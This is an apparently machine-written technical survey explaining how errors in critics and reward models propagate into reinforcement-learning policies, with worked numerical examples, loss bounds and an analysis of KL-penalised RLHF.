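# How errors in learned value functions carry over into the policies trained on them

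## Value functions, reward models and how policies are trained on them

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program learns to act from rewards, numbers that measure how well it is doing. A simulated robot might receive a reward for forward speed a hundred times a second, while a game program might receive 1 for a win and nothing before the end. A chat assistant might receive one score per finished answer, but nobody can write down a formula that separates good answers from bad ones. Because rewards can come late or be impossible to compute directly, developers often train a second model to estimate how good a state, an action or an answer is, and the program learns from those estimates.

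A critic predicts future reward, a reward model scores an outcome, and an advantage estimate compares one action with the program's usual behaviour. "Value model" is a convenient term for all of these estimates. Every value model makes some errors, and training can copy them into the program's behaviour, amplify them, cancel them or leave them with no effect.

### States, actions and values

At each step the program is in a state s, takes an action a, receives a reward r and moves to a new state. The policy, written π(a|s), is the rule or model that chooses the action, usually by giving each possible action a probability. The return is the total reward from some step onward, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

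Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

With γ = 1 a reward counts in full however late it arrives. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of its size.

The value function V(s) is the expected return from state s under a given policy. Q(s,a) is the expected return after taking action a in s and then following the policy. The advantage, A(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s), measures how much better an action is than the policy's average at that state.

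A small example makes these concrete. Suppose a program starts in state s₀ and can go left or right. Going left pays 0 and leads to s₁, where the action "up" pays 10 and the action "down" pays 0. Going right pays 2 and leads to s₂, where the only action pays 1. Then the episode ends. Let γ be 0.9, and let the policy pick each available action with equal probability. Then:

- V(s₁) = ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and V(s₂) = 1.
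- Q(s₀, left) = 0 + 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and Q(s₀, right) = 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.
- V(s₀) = ½ × 4.5 + ½ × 2.9 = 3.7.
- A(s₀, left) = +0.8, and A(s₀, right) = −0.8.

Going left has the higher value, even though going right has the higher immediate reward. The action gap at a state is the difference in value between the best and second-best actions, here 4.5 − 2.9 = 1.6.

If the policy then learns to choose "up" every time it reaches s₁, V(s₁) rises to 10 and Q(s₀, left) rises to 9, even though no reward has changed. Values depend on the policy as well as the task, so a critic that was accurate early in training can become wrong just because the policy has changed.

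*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) applies this vocabulary to language models, which write text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. The state is the prompt plus the text so far, the action is the next token, and the policy is the language model itself. The state and action fully determine the next state, which is the current state with the new token added to the end. The reward is typically zero until the answer is complete, and γ is usually 1. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) uses a coarser view, in which the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action.

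### Learning a value function

The simplest method is to run the policy, record the returns and fit a model to them. Schulman, Moritz and colleagues (2015) train their critic this way in *High-Dimensional Continuous Control Using Generalized Advantage Estimation*, minimizing the squared difference between V(s) and the discounted reward that actually followed s. However, returns from single runs are noisy. In the example, a run from s₀ returns 9 a quarter of the time, 0 a quarter of the time and 2.9 otherwise. The average is the correct 3.7, but no single run comes very close to it. Averaging the returns of many runs from the same state gives a Monte Carlo value, which takes a lot of computation but is a good standard for checking a critic.

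The alternative uses a consistency condition, the Bellman equation. The value of a state must equal the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state that comes next:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s′ is the next state and E is the average over possible outcomes. A critic can therefore learn from one step of experience, using its own estimate of V(s′) in place of the rewards from the rest of the run. Training a value estimate towards a target that contains another value estimate is called bootstrapping. It reduces noise, because the target for going left no longer depends on whether the run later happened to go up or down. It also carries errors from one estimate into another. If the critic puts V(s₁) at 7 instead of 5, the target for going left becomes 6.3 instead of 4.5.

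Bootstrapping has variants that learn the values of different policies. The SARSA method uses the action that the policy really took next, and so learns the value of that policy, clumsiness included. Q-learning uses the best next action according to the current estimates:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

where α sets the size of the step. In the example, SARSA under the half-and-half policy heads for Q(s₀, left) = 4.5 and Q-learning heads for 9. Yang and colleagues illustrate the difference with Cliff Walking, a textbook task in which the shortest path runs along the edge of a cliff. Q-learning settles on the edge, because its targets assume perfect play from then on. SARSA counts the occasional exploratory step over the side and settles on a longer, safer path.

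Q-learning uses the highest estimated action value, even when that estimate is too high. This can lead to overestimation bias, a systematic tendency of estimates to lie above the true values. The problem is worse in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from a fixed dataset and cannot try actions to see what happens. The highest estimate may then belong to an out-of-distribution action, one unlike those in the data, for which the critic's estimate is little more than a guess.

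*Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) describes implicit Q-learning (IQL), which avoids such actions. IQL fits V(s) to the Q-values of actions in the dataset, using a squared error weighted by τ for actions with Q above V and by 1 − τ for the others. At s₁, where up and down are equally common in the data, τ = 0.5 gives the plain average of 5. With τ = 0.9, the result is 9, close to the maximum of 10, and the critic is never evaluated on actions outside the data.

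### Reward models

A critic needs a reward to predict. A chat assistant often has none, so reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) supplies one. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes a setting where the true reward function is unknown and developers learn a substitute from people's judgments, separately from the policy. Training uses this learned score, the proxy reward, in place of the true reward, which is the quantity developers want to increase.

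People find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one, so the data usually consist of pairs. An annotator sees two answers, y₁ and y₂, to the same prompt x and picks the better. The Bradley–Terry model turns such choices into scores. It assumes that every answer has a hidden quality r(x,y) and that the chance of preferring one answer depends only on the difference:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

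When two answers have equal scores, annotators prefer each one half the time. They prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when it leads by 1 point, and about 88% when it leads by 2.

The reward model is usually a language model whose output layer gives a single number instead of a next token. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives its training loss for each pair of answers as −log σ(score of the chosen answer − score of the rejected one). The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points. Training reduces the loss by raising the chosen answer's score relative to the rejected one's.

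The likelihood depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 100 to the score of every answer to a prompt doesn't change the likelihood, so the comparisons don't determine the absolute level of the scores. The basic model also assumes that all annotators judge by the same hidden scale. Liu and colleagues point out that real annotators differ in expertise, attention and values, and that ignoring this can bias the reward estimate.

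It is easy to confuse a reward model with a value function, since both attach a number to a piece of text. Lambert compares the common types, including two that developers use mostly for reasoning tasks:

| Model | What it predicts | What it learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | The quality of a whole answer | Comparisons between answers to the same prompt |
| Outcome reward model | At each token, the probability that the answer will end up correct | Finished answers with a right-or-wrong label |
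| Process reward model | Whether each reasoning step is sound | Labels on individual steps |
| Value function | The reward still to come from this point | Returns from the current policy's own attempts |

When the policy changes, the value of an unfinished answer can change, but the reward model's score for a finished answer should not. Suppose the policy gives a half-written answer a good ending, worth 4 points, half the time and a bad ending, worth 0, the rest of the time. The half-written answer then has a value of 2. If the policy improves until it finds the good ending nine times in ten, that value rises to 3.6, while the reward model should still score the two finished answers 4 and 0.

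Value functions and reward models can overlap. With γ = 1 and a single right-or-wrong reward at the end, a value function and an outcome reward model predict almost the same thing. The main difference is that the value function's targets change during training, while the reward model's labels are fixed. Some process reward models get their step labels by running a policy repeatedly from a partial solution and checking the final answers, which amounts to a Monte Carlo estimate of that policy's value.

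When a program can check the result, as with code that has unit tests, developers can use that check instead of a learned reward. A critic, if there is one, is then the only value model used in training.

### Routes from scores to behaviour

Policy extraction is the step that turns a value function into a policy. Several methods do this, using the value function's scores in quite different ways.

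The most direct way to get a policy from a value function is greedy choice, which takes the action with the highest Q(s,a) in every state. Q-learning works this way and needs no separate policy. But this only works if the actions can be listed. A simulated humanoid with ten motors has actions that can't be listed, because each motor has a continuous range of settings.

For such problems, DDPG, TD3 and SAC train a separate policy, the actor, by following the critic's gradient. The actor proposes an action, and the algorithm computes how the critic's score would change if each motor setting moved slightly, then adjusts the actor to raise the score. On a fixed dataset, the actor could easily end up choosing actions the critic has never seen, so a common version, DDPG+BC, adds a term for imitating the data. Park and colleagues write the objective as maximizing Q(s, μ(s)) + α log π(a|s), averaged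 over the dataset, where μ(s) is the actor's mean action, a is the action in the data and α sets the weight on imitation. Yang and colleagues report that nobody has yet trained language models this way. Backpropagating through a large critic takes a great deal of computation, and the existing versions for discrete actions do not scale to vocabularies of 32,000 to 150,000 tokens.

Policy-gradient methods use the scores more loosely. The policy acts, and training then makes each action it took more or less likely in proportion to an estimated advantage Âₜ:

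gradient = E[∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ) Âₜ]

Here the critic supplies a baseline, which training subtracts from the return to reduce noise, and never proposes an action. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced the best-known method of this kind, proximal policy optimization (PPO). To restrain changes to the policy, PPO tracks the ratio of an action's new probability to its old one and removes the incentive to push that ratio beyond a narrow band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, in any one round of updates.

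The advantage estimate in PPO usually comes from the 2015 paper by Schulman and colleagues, which gave generalized advantage estimation (GAE) its name. It starts from the one-step surprise, the gap between what the critic predicted and what it predicts one step later:

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

GAE then adds up the surprises along the run, with weights that fade at a rate set by a second parameter, λ:

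Âₜ = δₜ + (γλ)δₜ₊₁ + (γλ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

In the example's run "left, up", with a perfectly accurate critic, the surprise is 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 3.7 = 0.8 at s₀ and 10 − 5 = 5 at s₁. With λ = 0, the advantage estimate at s₀ is 0.8, which is the true advantage of going left. With λ = 1, it is 0.8 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.3, the actual return of 9 minus the baseline of 3.7. If the run had gone down instead of up, the λ = 1 estimate would have been −3.7. Setting λ = 1 therefore gives noisy estimates based on actual outcomes, while a λ below 1 reduces the noise but lets errors in the critic bias the gradient.

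In language-model training, the critic has become optional. PPO typically needs one about as large as the policy, which takes a lot of memory. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the DeepSeek paper that introduced group relative policy optimization (GRPO), gives another reason to omit the critic. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it harder to train a critic that is accurate at every earlier token.

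GRPO instead samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the advantage for every token in that answer. REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) is similar, but it subtracts the mean reward of the other answers and does not divide by the standard deviation. If two of four answers are right and earn 1 while the others earn 0, GRPO gives the right answers an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, while RLOO gives them +⅔ and −⅔.

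The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes how DeepSeek used GRPO again for a general-purpose model. Yang and colleagues call critic-free methods the practical default for language models. Dropping the critic removes its errors but not those of the reward model, if there is one.

Weighted imitation keeps the policy closer to the data by training it to copy the actions in a dataset, with more weight on the good ones. In advantage-weighted regression (AWR), each recorded action gets the weight e^(α(Q(s,a) − V(s))), where a larger α shifts more of the weight to actions with higher advantages. With α = 1, the example's advantages of +0.8 and −0.8 give weights of about 2.2 and 0.45, so going left counts about five times as much as going right. A cruder form samples many answers from a language model and trains on those that score well. Distillation is the general name for training a policy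 to imitate what a value model scores highly.

Best-of-N selection draws N candidates from an existing policy and uses the one with the highest score, leaving the policy itself unchanged. The scores can come from a critic in robotics or from a reward model in chat assistants. A larger N gives the scores more influence over the result. At N = 1 they have none, and at N = 1,000 the selected candidate has an exceptionally high score, which may reflect real quality or an error in the value model.

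RLHF, finally, usually combines a reward model with a leash. Training starts from a reference policy, π_ref, normally the model as it stood after learning from human demonstrations, and charges the new policy for moving away from it. Liu and colleagues give the objective, here with β for the strength of the penalty:

maximize over π: E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over prompts and the new policy's answers. It is zero when the two policies agree. An answer that is ten times as likely under the new policy as under the reference contributes log 10, or about 2.3, which subtracts 0.12 points of reward at β = 0.05 and 2.3 points at β = 1. A small β therefore means strong optimization of the score. The optimal policy under this objective is exactly the reference policy with its answers reweighted by an exponential of their reward.

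The penalty is there because the reward is a proxy for the true reward. Overoptimization is further training that raises the proxy while the true reward stalls or falls.

The KL penalty can be used with different optimization algorithms. With PPO, developers usually subtract it from the reward at each token, whereas with GRPO they add it directly to the loss. The PPO version of RLHF uses four models: the policy, the frozen reference, the reward model and the critic. The reward model and the critic are both value models, and they can make different errors about the same answer.

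### From an error in the scores to a fault in the policy

If the critic in the example overrates s₂, putting it at 2 instead of 1, its estimate for going right rises from 2.9 to 3.8. This does no harm to a greedy policy, which still goes left because the estimate for going left is 4.5. A policy that learns by weighted imitation does change, because going left now counts only twice as much as going right, instead of five times as much. If the critic puts s₂ at 4, the estimate for going right becomes 5.6, and the greedy policy switches to the worse action. Whether an error does harm depends on its size, where it occurs and how the policy learns.

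The question is how an error in the scores affects the policy on each route. In 2015, Schulman and colleagues had already listed the relationship between value-function error and policy-gradient error as a topic for future work, noting that an answer would let developers choose a better measure of error when they fit a critic.

Several kinds of evidence bear on how errors in value functions carry over into policies. Mathematical results bound how much a policy can lose for a given error, or show which errors affect the policy at all. Experiments in games and simulated robots compare a critic's predictions with the returns the policy actually gets, and experiments on fixed datasets hold the critic constant while varying the extraction method. Some reward-model studies construct a setting where the true reward is available, so that the error can be measured. In language-model training, researchers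 can restart generation from any point in an answer and check the critic against Monte Carlo values. Other evidence comes from faults that were discovered in Go programs and chat assistants after training and then traced back to their causes.

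## Theory: how much a policy can lose when its value function is wrong

A tiny error in the estimates can change a greedy policy's choice, and the policy may face the same choice thousands of times in one run. In the early 1990s, researchers were replacing exact tables of values with approximations such as neural networks, and it was unclear whether small errors could cause arbitrarily bad behaviour. Singh and Yee (1994), in *An Upper Bound on the Loss from Approximate Optimal-Value Functions*, proved that they cannot. Their short proof tightens a 1987 result by Dimitri Bertsekas.

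### A ceiling on the loss

Let V*(s) be the optimal value of state s, the highest expected return that any policy can get from there. Suppose an estimate V̂ is within ε of V* in every state. The greedy policy π picks the action with the highest expected r + γV̂(s′), where r is the reward, γ is the discount factor and s′ is the next state. If V^π(s) is the expected return of π from state s, then the policy's loss there, V*(s) − V^π(s), is at most 2γε/(1−γ).

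The proof starts from the state z where the loss is largest. Let a be an optimal action at z, and let b be the action the greedy policy picks there.

1. Because the policy picked b, b looks at least as good as a: r(z,a) + γE[V̂(s′) | a] ≤ r(z,b) + γE[V̂(s′) | b].
2. Putting V* in place of V̂ changes each side by at most γε. Therefore Q*(z,a) − Q*(z,b) ≤ 2γε. A single wrong choice costs at most 2γε if the program acts optimally from then on.
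3. The greedy policy may not act optimally from then on. It also has the loss of whatever state comes next, so L(z) ≤ 2γε + γE[L(s′) | b].
4. No state has a larger loss than z, so L(z) ≤ 2γε + γL(z). Rearranging gives L(z) ≤ 2γε/(1−γ).

With γ = 0.99, the bound is 198ε. If the critic estimates Q-values instead, the same argument gives 2ε/(1−γ), or 200ε.

A loss this large requires errors that favour the wrong action at every step. Suppose an agent can stay where it is, with a reward of −2γε per step, or leave for an exit state where nothing more happens. Leaving at once is optimal, and both states have a true value of 0. Suppose also that the learned value function overrates the current state by ε and underrates the exit by ε. Staying then appears to be worth −2γε + γε = −γε, and leaving also appears to be worth −γε. The two actions tie, and a slightly smaller penalty for staying would make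 it look better. An agent that stays faces the same choice at the next step and stays again. With γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, it loses 1.98 per step forever, a discounted total of 198.

Singh and Yee point out that a policy can have a small loss in this sense and still fail completely at the task. If the only reward is 1 for reaching a goal 100 steps away and γ is 0.9, the discounted value of reaching the goal is about 0.00003 at the start, so a policy that never gets there loses only that much.

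### Repeated rounds of evaluation and improvement

Many critics estimate the value of the current policy rather than V*. Training then alternates between fitting a critic to the current policy and making the policy greedy with respect to that critic. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis analysed this procedure, called approximate policy iteration, in their 1996 book *Neuro-Dynamic Programming*. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, restate the result for a single round: if the critic is within ε of the current policy's values everywhere, the new policy can be worse than the old one by at most 2γε/(1−γ).

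Over many rounds, the distance from the optimal policy follows the inequality

lossₖ₊₁ ≤ γ lossₖ + 2γε/(1−γ)

In the long run, the loss is at most 2γε/(1−γ)², which is 19,800ε at γ = 0.99. One factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because a policy can repeat a mistake at every step. The other arises because, at this γ, each round is guaranteed to remove only 1% of the loss left from earlier rounds, while the critic's new errors can add as much as 198ε.

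These bounds use the largest error in any state, including states that the program never enters. Kakade and Langford proved an exact identity, now known as the performance difference lemma, that shows which states count. For any two policies π and π′,

V^π′(s₀) − V^π(s₀) = E[A^π(s₀,a₀) + γA^π(s₁,a₁) + γ²A^π(s₂,a₂) + …]

where the states and actions come from running the new policy π′ and the advantages are those of the old policy π. The proof is a cancellation. On average, each advantage equals r + γV^π(s′) − V^π(s). In the discounted sum, every intermediate value appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, which leaves the total reward of π′ minus V^π(s₀).

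In the left-or-right example, the discounted advantages along the run "left, up" added up to 5.3, which is exactly how much a policy that always makes that run gains over the old random policy. A mistaken choice in a state the new policy never reaches would not change this sum.

This makes training difficult because the critic learns from states the old policy visited, while the new policy's performance depends on the states it visits itself. Kakade and Langford's conservative policy iteration mixes a small share α of the greedy policy into the old one, so that the visited states change slowly. The guarantee then depends on the critic's average error over those states rather than its worst error anywhere. But the guarantee is very conservative. If rewards and values both run from 0 to 1, γ = 0.99, and the greedy policy has an average advantage of 0.1, the recommended α is 0.00025 and the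 guaranteed improvement is 0.00125.

Concentrability coefficients, which Rémi Munos used in his analyses of approximate methods, turn an average error on one set of states into a bound on the loss elsewhere. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, defines a version based on the ratio between a state's probability after m steps of a policy and its probability under a reference distribution. For each policy, the largest ratio over states is weighted by γᵐ and summed over all m, and the coefficient is the largest such sum over policies. If a state makes up 1% of the reference distribution and some policy has a 50% chance of being there after m steps, the ratio for that state is 50. If the reference distribution leaves out a state that some policy can reach, the coefficient is infinite and the bound is useless. Bounds based on such ratios allow for every conceivable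 error. Lin, Miao and Zhang (2026), in *Finite-Sample Theory for Fitted Q-Iteration When Actions Are Functions*, count only errors that the fitted critic could make, which can give a finite guarantee even for some actions outside the data.

### Why the loss is usually smaller

The action gap at the start of the left-or-right example was 1.6. If each estimate is off by less than 0.8, half the gap, left still has the higher estimate and the greedy policy does not change. Larger errors can also be harmless if they shift both estimates in the same direction.

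A larger gap between two actions' true values makes choosing the worse action more harmful but also less likely, because it takes a larger error to reverse their order. *Classification-based Approximate Policy Iteration* (2014) describes this trade-off, and *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) places the harm at intermediate gaps, about as large as the noise. For example, suppose the error in the difference between the two value estimates follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the action with the higher estimate then loses an average of about 0.05 in value for a gap of 0.1, 0.17 for a gap of 0.75 and 0.004 for a gap of 3.

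Farahmand turned this into a theorem for problems with two actions. It assumes that small gaps are rare: the probability of a gap between 0 and t is at most c·t^ζ, where a larger ζ means fewer close calls. If every Q-estimate is within ε of Q*, the greedy policy can only go wrong in states where the gap is at most 2ε. Each such mistake costs at most 2ε, and the share of states where it can happen is at most c(2ε)^ζ. Multiplying the two, and then by the concentrability coefficient C, gives

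average loss ≤ C · c · (2ε)^(1+ζ)

The bound is proportional to the error when ζ = 0, as before, and to its square when ζ = 1, so halving the error then cuts the bound to a quarter. Farahmand illustrates this with a random walk on a chain of 500 states, using γ = 0.95. After k rounds of value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to every state, the value error had shrunk roughly like γᵏ and the policy's loss roughly like γ^(1.85k). At those rates, 50 rounds reduce the error to about 8% of its initial size and the loss to about 1%.

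*A Convergence Framework for Deep V-Learning* (Kolomeytsev, 2026) extends the analysis to programs that learn V and use a predictive model to choose among two or more actions. When the loss is averaged over states, the exponent is again one plus the margin exponent. A one-step problem attains this exponent, so no proof can improve it without further assumptions. Kolomeytsev also constructs a case in which a persistent error in the action scores keeps the loss above zero.

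Action gaps disappear when actions are continuous, as with a motor setting or a price, because some other action is always almost as good as the best one. *Fast Convergence of Policy Regret in Learning Stochastic Optimal Control* (Wang, Blanchet and Glynn, 2026) replaces the gap with how steeply the true value falls away from the best action and how smoothly the critic's error varies from one action to the next.

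Suppose the true value of action a is −a², so the best action is 0, and the critic's estimate is −a² + 0.1a + 5. The estimate is off by 5 at the best action, but the greedy policy loses only 0.0025, because it picks a = 0.05, where the true value is −0.0025. The constant 5 has no effect on the choice. The 0.1a term shifts the action slightly, which loses little because the true value is nearly flat near its peak. More generally, if the true value falls by at least g·d² at distance d from the best action and the error changes by at most Λ·d over that distance, the greedy action is at most Λ/g away from the best one and loses at most Λ²/g.

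In this case, if the critic's error falls like 1/√n with n data points, the policy's regret (its loss relative to the optimal policy) falls like 1/n. A hundred times as much data makes the critic's error ten times smaller and the regret a hundred times smaller. Wang and colleagues prove that their rates are the best possible, apart from a logarithmic factor in a borderline case. If the error is not smooth across actions, regret can fall as slowly as the critic's error.

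### Making the gap wider

If large gaps protect a policy, it might help to train the critic to widen them. *Increasing the Action Gap* (Bellemare, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2016) starts with an example in which an agent can eat cake for a reward of 1, with a 50% chance of falling into a permanently bad state, or abstain for no reward. Abstaining is worth 0, and eating once, then abstaining forever, is worth −ε. The gap is therefore ε, and an error of that size in the critic can make the agent eat cake at every opportunity, which is the worst policy available.

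That policy has a value of −ε/(1 − γ/2), or about −1.98ε at γ = 0.99. Its loss is a hundredth of the worst case for the stay-or-leave program, because the cake eater soon falls into the bad state and has no more choices to get wrong. A mistake across a small gap loses little each time, and the total loss depends on how often the policy can repeat it.

Bellemare and colleagues changed the Bellman update so that, when an action leads back to the same state, the critic calculates the action's value as if the program will repeat it. In the cake example this widens the gap from ε to ε/(1 − γ/2) and leaves the best action the same. They tested the new update on a simulated bicycle that had to stay upright and reach a goal a kilometre away. Each step lasted a hundredth of a second and hardly affected the outcome, so the gaps were tiny. With a coarse grid for the value function, the ordinary update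 at first produced policies that circled the goal for ever, while the new update soon produced successful rides. Gap-widening updates also improved a neural-network Q-learner in tests on 60 Atari games.

Later results suggest that the size of the gap is less decisive. In a chain example in *Robust Action Gap Increasing with Clipped Advantage Learning* (2022), a gap-widening update reached a mean gap of 163.33, compared with 1.65 for the ordinary update. But it took 138 iterations to reach the optimal policy, compared with 78, because it also strengthened early wrong choices. *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) examined why low discount factors often hurt learning. It proposes that the gaps differ too much in size between states, having found that neither small gaps nor gaps that are small relative to the values explained the problem.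 A network whose errors are about equally large everywhere would then choose well in some states and almost at random in others.

Bootstrapping can also make the critic misrank actions even when the gap between their true values is large. If the critic badly overrates a whole region of states, updates carry the error back to the actions that lead there, and a clearly inferior action can end up with the highest estimated value.

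### When the error falls and the policy gets worse

These bounds limit the loss for a given error, but they don't imply that a critic with less error gives a better policy. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999, a technical report not posted to a preprint server until December 2025) shows that a critic with less error can give a worse policy. For example, if two states are worth 10 and 5, estimates of 15 and 0 are each off by 5 but put the states in the right order, while estimates of 7 and 8 are each off by only 3 but put them in the wrong order.

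Training can move a critic from the first kind of estimate to the second. The paper's example has two states, A and B, and two actions. One action leads to A with probability 0.8, and the other leads to B with probability 0.8. The only reward is 1 for moving from B to B, so the best policy always chooses the action that favors B. Under this policy, with a discount factor of 0.5, A is worth 0.64 and B is worth 1.44. The critic has one adjustable number, w, and estimates A at 2w and B at w, so it ranks B above A only if w is negative.

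Weaver and Baxter started with w = −10, which gives estimates of −20 for A and −10 for B. Both are far too low, but they are in the right order. They then trained the critic on experience from the optimal policy with temporal-difference learning, a standard way of fitting V. This gave w = 0.88 and estimates of 1.76 and 0.88, the closest this critic can get to the true values. The mean squared error, weighted by how often the policy visits each state, fell from about 190 to 0.5. But A now ranks above B, so a program that moves toward the state with the higher estimate follows the worst policy instead of the best. Including the immediate reward in the comparison, as Singh and Yee's greedy policy does, would correct the choice in B but not in A.

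The example depends on a critic that is too simple to represent the true values, so the paper also tests for the effect in backgammon. Evaluators with 209 inputs and no hidden layer were trained by self-play and tested against a fixed program called PUBEVAL. In about half the runs, the win rate rose, dropped noticeably and then recovered to about 80%. The dip also appeared against other opponents.

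During self-play, the true values change with the policy, which makes it hard to tell whether the critic is becoming more accurate. Weaver and Baxter therefore took a network from the start of a dip, after 6,500 games, and kept it fixed as the player. They trained a copy on the fixed network's games and measured the copy's value error on 2,000 positions, playing each one out 200 times to get a Monte Carlo value. The copy's win rate against PUBEVAL fell from 0.46 to 0.30. Its value error rose at first, then fell by half while its play continued to get worse.

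The detailed measurements come from one run of a very simple network, and the self-play runs did recover. The results therefore show that value error can be misleading during training, but not how often this happens in larger networks. Perfect values for the fixed player would have produced play at least as good as that player's own, so the problem arose while the learned values were still imperfect.

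Weaver and Baxter addressed this problem by training on the difference in value between the two states a decision could lead to. In the two-state example, their method takes w to about −0.98, where the policy is optimal even though the mean squared error is about 6, twelve times as large as at w = 0.88. They also tried both methods on the acrobot, a simulated two-link robot that swings like a gymnast on a bar, using a critic whose only input ranked states the wrong way round. Ordinary temporal-difference training led to a policy with a value of 0.4, while training on differences led to one with a value of 24.4.

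### What the bounds can show about neural networks

Nobody knows ε for a neural network, because measuring it would require V*. One can instead measure how much the estimates violate the Bellman equation. If the largest violation in any state is δ, then ε is at most δ/(1−γ), and *Upper bounds on policy loss* (2023) gives the resulting limit on the loss as 2γδ/(1−γ)². At γ = 0.99 that is 19,800δ. Finding δ still requires checking every state, and training a network on samples does not bound the violation in states it has not seen.

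The bounds are also too large to be useful in practice. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and γ is 0.99, no return can exceed 100, so no policy can lose more than that. The bound of 198ε reaches 100 when ε is about 0.5, which is half a percent of the range of possible returns. For approximate policy iteration, the bound reaches 100 when ε is about 0.005. Language-model training usually sets γ to 1, which makes the formula infinite. For an answer of H tokens, the same reasoning gives a bound of 2Hε, since each choice can lose at most 2ε. With 1,000 tokens and a final score between 0 and 1, this bound exceeds the largest possible loss once ε passes 0.0005.

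The bounds are more useful for comparing situations. They suggest that a given error does more damage when episodes are long, when the new policy visits states that are rare in the data, and when the errors differ between the actions the policy is choosing among. The action-gap results explain how a policy can be nearly optimal while its critic's value estimates are still very inaccurate.

Whether training will produce an accurate critic is a separate question. Singh and Yee noted in 1994 that there were few guarantees that it would. In *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, Rawat (2026) still finds no guarantee of global convergence outside small problems whose values are stored in a table, and warns that the algorithms can settle on a poor policy without any sign that something is wrong.

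Kolomeytsev's analysis shows how much we have to assume for the theory to apply to a neural network. It splits the error in each update into six parts, from fitting the network, reusing old transitions, constructing the targets, sampling from stored experience, choosing actions with imperfect scores and exploring. If all six shrink, so does the policy's expected loss. The paper proves that this happens for an idealized procedure with fresh data in every round, a nearly optimal fit and exact action scores. For ordinary training by gradient descent on stored experience, it states how fast the six errors would have to shrink but does not prove that they do.

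## Theory: reward errors when the policy is held near its starting point

A policy trained with a KL penalty changes gradually as reward errors grow, whereas a greedy policy changes only when an error reverses the order of two actions. An exact formula gives each answer's new probability in terms of its starting probability, its score and the penalty strength β.

### The tilted policy

Let π₀ be the starting policy and r(y) the score of answer y to some prompt. Training maximizes E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀). Consider the policy

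π*(y) = π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Dividing by Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log(π*(y)/π₀(y)) + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives, for any policy π,

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term on the right does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is never negative and is zero only when π = π*, so π* is the unique optimum.

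This reweighting is called exponential tilting. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) traces the formula to information theory papers from 1966 and 1975. When β is very large, the policy stays at π₀. As β approaches 0, all the probability moves to the highest-scoring answer that π₀ can produce. If an answer's starting probability is zero, it stays zero however high the answer's score.

*GARDO* (2025), which deals with image generators, compares two outputs under the tilted policy:

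π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = π₀(y₁)/π₀(y₂) × e^((r(y₁) − r(y₂))/β)

If the reward model overrates y₁ by d points and scores y₂ correctly, this ratio is too high by a factor of e^(d/β). For an error of one point, the factor is 2.7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 0.1. If the reward model overrates every answer to a prompt by the same amount, the errors cancel, so the undetermined absolute level of the scores doesn't affect the policy.

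The formula assumes that training finds the exact optimum and that the policy can represent it. PPO only approximates that optimum. In many papers, β is the inverse of the penalty strength, so a large β means strong optimization. Their results appear below with β as the penalty strength.

### Three answers and one bad score

Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, with starting probabilities of 0.60, 0.38 and 0.02. Their true rewards are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1. The reward model scores the first two correctly but gives the third 1.2. The tilted policy then does the following:

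| β | First answer | Second answer | Third answer | Expected proxy reward | Expected true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.380 | 0.020 | 0.628 | 0.606 |
| 1 | 0.520 | 0.445 | 0.035 | 0.658 | 0.619 |
| 0.4 | 0.395 | 0.529 | 0.076 | 0.712 | 0.629 |
| 0.2 | 0.202 | 0.574 | 0.223 | 0.829 | 0.583 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.253 | 0.727 | 1.085 | 0.285 |

At first, the policy gains more by moving from the first answer to the second than it loses by producing the third more often. Below β = 0.4, the loss from the third answer is larger than the gain. With correct scores, the expected true reward at β = 0.1 would be 0.778.

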